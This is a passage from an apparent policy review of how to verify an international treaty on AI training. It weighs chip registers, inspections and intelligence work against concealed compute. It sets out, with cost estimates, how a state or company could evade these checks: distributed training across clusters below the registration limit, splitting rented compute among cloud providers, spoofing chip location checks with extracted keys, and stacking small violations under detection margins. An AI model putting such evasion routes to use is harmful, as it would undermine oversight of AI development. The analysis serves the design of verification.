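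Scher cites this count's finding that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. A limit on total computation equal to that used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could do in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, but some of these needed many chips to test. The experiments on ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training data structures among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

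Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work showing that the ideas still worked in large models, methods that closed companies kept secret, and everything after pre-training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips might have used them more carefully.

The missing work at scale matters most. Scher reports that, according to practitioners, many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A secret group trying to advance the frontier would therefore need far more than eight chips. The initial experiments are also growing. If the trends Barnett found continue to 2028, the median innovation will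 take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

This is a good reply where the forbidden method is new, but weaker where someone else has already shown that the method works at scale. Looped layers are public knowledge, so a prover that wanted to use them could skip much of the research and go straight to training.

### Training in clusters too small to register

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty's whitelist begins to apply. A prover could therefore violate the whitelist with one unregistered cluster. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take the same cluster about five years, so a secret run of that size would need several clusters working together.

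*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what this would cost. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for sites to exchange gradients at every step. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites average their changes. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments to find the cheapest hardware for runs of different sizes, assuming connections of 100 megabits per second and no cluster above the treaty's limit.

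| Target (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Efficient run that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column is lower for the larger runs because a small cluster can hold only a small model. In the largest run, each pair of clusters shares a model with 180 billion weights and trains it on far more text than is efficient for its size. So a prover could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, but its model would be only as good as one from an efficient run with a fifth of the compute.

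Spreading out the work also means buying many more chips. The largest run would use about 75,000 H100s. About 2,000 H100s in one building, running at 40% of full speed with the same 8-bit arithmetic, could complete that run in the same time.

That time is 740 days. Rahman gets it from a formula for the longest run worth doing,

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips, better software or more money. At recent growth rates T is about four and a half months, but Rahman expects a treaty to slow progress enough to raise it to about two years. A secret project that lasts two years also gives the verifier two years to find it.

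Rahman also makes two assumptions that favour the prover, namely that the prover has as much good text as it needs (tens of trillions of tokens for the largest runs) and that no cluster ever reports late. Rahman had to extrapolate the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, while the largest run considered has more than 2,000 copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The $1.6 million estimate is therefore fairly credible, since it concerns a run only about twice that size, but the $3.8 billion estimate is less so, since it concerns one 200 times as large.

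A prover could also rent chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", where a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The companies would probably have to share information to detect this.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over all such computing. That may be right for a training run on 32 chips, but it seems too pessimistic for the largest runs, because 75,000 data-centre chips are not ordinary computers.

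### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a state can hide a building or split a training run across many small sites. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier checks the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

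Suppose a register lists 10 million chips and a prover has secretly moved 75,000 of them, enough for Rahman's largest run. If the verifier asks to see 400 chips chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the prover moved only 32 chips, enough for the $1.6 million run, the chance is about 0.1%.

Chips that never entered the register are harder to find, because the verifier can't select them for inspection. Instead, it has to compare the number of chips that factories made with the number that owners registered or destroyed. If 1% of 10 million chips were unaccounted for, those 100,000 chips would be more than the largest run needs. Records are likely to be least complete for chips sold before the register existed, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of these chips afterwards.

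New chips could report their own location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. But an owner who extracted the chip's private key could send the reply from somewhere else. Rahman adds that many existing chips can't get this feature through an update, and that a secret run could combine them with newer ones.

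Rahman would also change which clusters owners must register. Fifty A100s, an older type of chip, have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times as much memory, so they can hold a larger model. Rahman therefore proposes a second limit, on memory, of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. It wouldn't affect the cheapest and most expensive runs in the table, which already use clusters of exactly 16 H100s. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size limit itself, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

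MIRI suggests making chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. If most new chips were of this kind, a verifier would have fewer chips to track closely. However, they would have to resist modification by a state.

### Intelligence and inspections

Rahman judged how well several measures would work against distributed training, and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
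| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

None of these measures rates "high" against a state. A private group that spends billions of dollars on chips will probably attract attention from suppliers, banks or tax authorities, but a state can hide the purchase in a military budget.

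Other states would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies. Satellites can spot a large data centre from its size and power supply, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as supplementary evidence because a state could build underground or underwater. Such construction would involve more contractors, though, any of whom might reveal it. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%, so a state might hide 5% of its computing power. For a state with a million H100s, that is 50,000 chips. They could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months if they were all in one hidden data centre and ran at 40% of full speed.

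Intelligence agencies can give a verifier a reason to inspect a site, but the verifier also needs the right to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. If a training run is distributed across several clusters, finding one may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman advises visiting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, because newer training methods let a run continue after it loses some of its sites.

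If every undeclared run above a certain size were a violation, inspectors wouldn't need to work out which architecture a hidden cluster was training. In this respect, an undeclared run is easier to deal with than a false declaration.

### Three proposals for a complete system

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors combined with re-running, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to cover all four of the verifier's tasks, so that verification still works if one layer fails.

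The six layers provide less redundancy against hidden chips than six independent layers would. The technical layers deal with hidden chips either by tracking every chip or by making chips or servers refuse forbidden work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the second approach would first require finding the factories and perhaps the older clusters, so both approaches depend on knowing where chips come from. The other three layers depend mostly on people, and a state may be able to keep a small, loyal team quiet.

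*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two technical systems that states could run side by side. In one, chips with confidential computing produce fingerprints of their work, and in the other, network devices fingerprint all traffic. In both, the prover later takes the matching data to a neutral data centre, which checks that data against the rule. Harack and colleagues leave undeclared sites mainly to intelligence agencies.

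In Scher and Thiergart's approach, the verifier first locates the chips, then excludes facilities that couldn't support a large training run. Operators of the remaining facilities account for how their chips' time was used, as Shavit proposes.

| Proposal | Ready now or soon | Needs research | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | All three technical layers | Depends on progress with a list of open problems |
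| Harack and colleagues | Intelligence; confidential computing on some chips | Network devices, a neutral data centre, protection against state hackers | Perhaps months for add-on devices; several years for new chip features |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, chip counts, cameras | Most other methods, including trusted data centres | Under two years to design and test one add-on processor; years for most methods |

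Harack and colleagues, the most optimistic, say that states can't yet verify rules about computation in data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Their estimate of months applies to building and installing simple devices, and they say that many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network system remain open. One of the hardest problems is how to tell from the data passing between chips that a cluster did only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The devices could therefore be ready before anyone knows how to interpret what they record. Scher and Thiergart made their estimate in November 2024, and Amodo Design's more recent pilot with network taps covers a single rack. For a rule about training methods, several years seems more realistic than several months.

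The proposals also differ in how small a project they try to catch. Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Rahman's $31 million run uses 544 chips, so their system would not cover it. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will become almost as efficient as ordinary training, so they would also check small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think this may be necessary. Checking small data centres would catch more violations, but inspectors would have to visit many universities and small companies that have done nothing wrong.

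### When two checks fail together

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both fail for the same reason, they miss the same violations, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

Real systems will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one shared weakness causes both checks to miss the same 10% of violations, and their other failures are independent. Each check then misses a ninth of the remaining violations, so both miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%, of all violations. Adding four more checks with the same weakness would only lower this to about 10%.

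Two checks share a weakness if, for example, both rely on the same records from the prover or on chips from the same manufacturer. Harack and colleagues try to avoid this by having one system rely on security features in chips and the other on network devices. But both systems use a neutral data centre, so someone who secretly controlled it might defeat both.

The chance of escaping detection can also be lower than 4%, because avoiding one check may expose a prover to another. For example, a state needs engineers to defeat a chip's security features, and those engineers could later report it.

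A prover can also combine small violations. Suppose energy readings leave 5.9% of the computing power at known sites unexplained, as in the best case Kimpson and colleagues calculated, and the prover hides another 5% elsewhere. It could then use nearly 11% of its computing power for forbidden work without exceeding either margin. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part at, for example, half of the total the rule allows.

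A check's average miss rate can also mislead a verifier, because a check may work very well against one violation and be useless against another. In the running example, re-running the declared training and tapping the declared cluster would always miss a secret run at another site. A verifier that already has both checks should next fund chip counting rather than a third check of the declared run.
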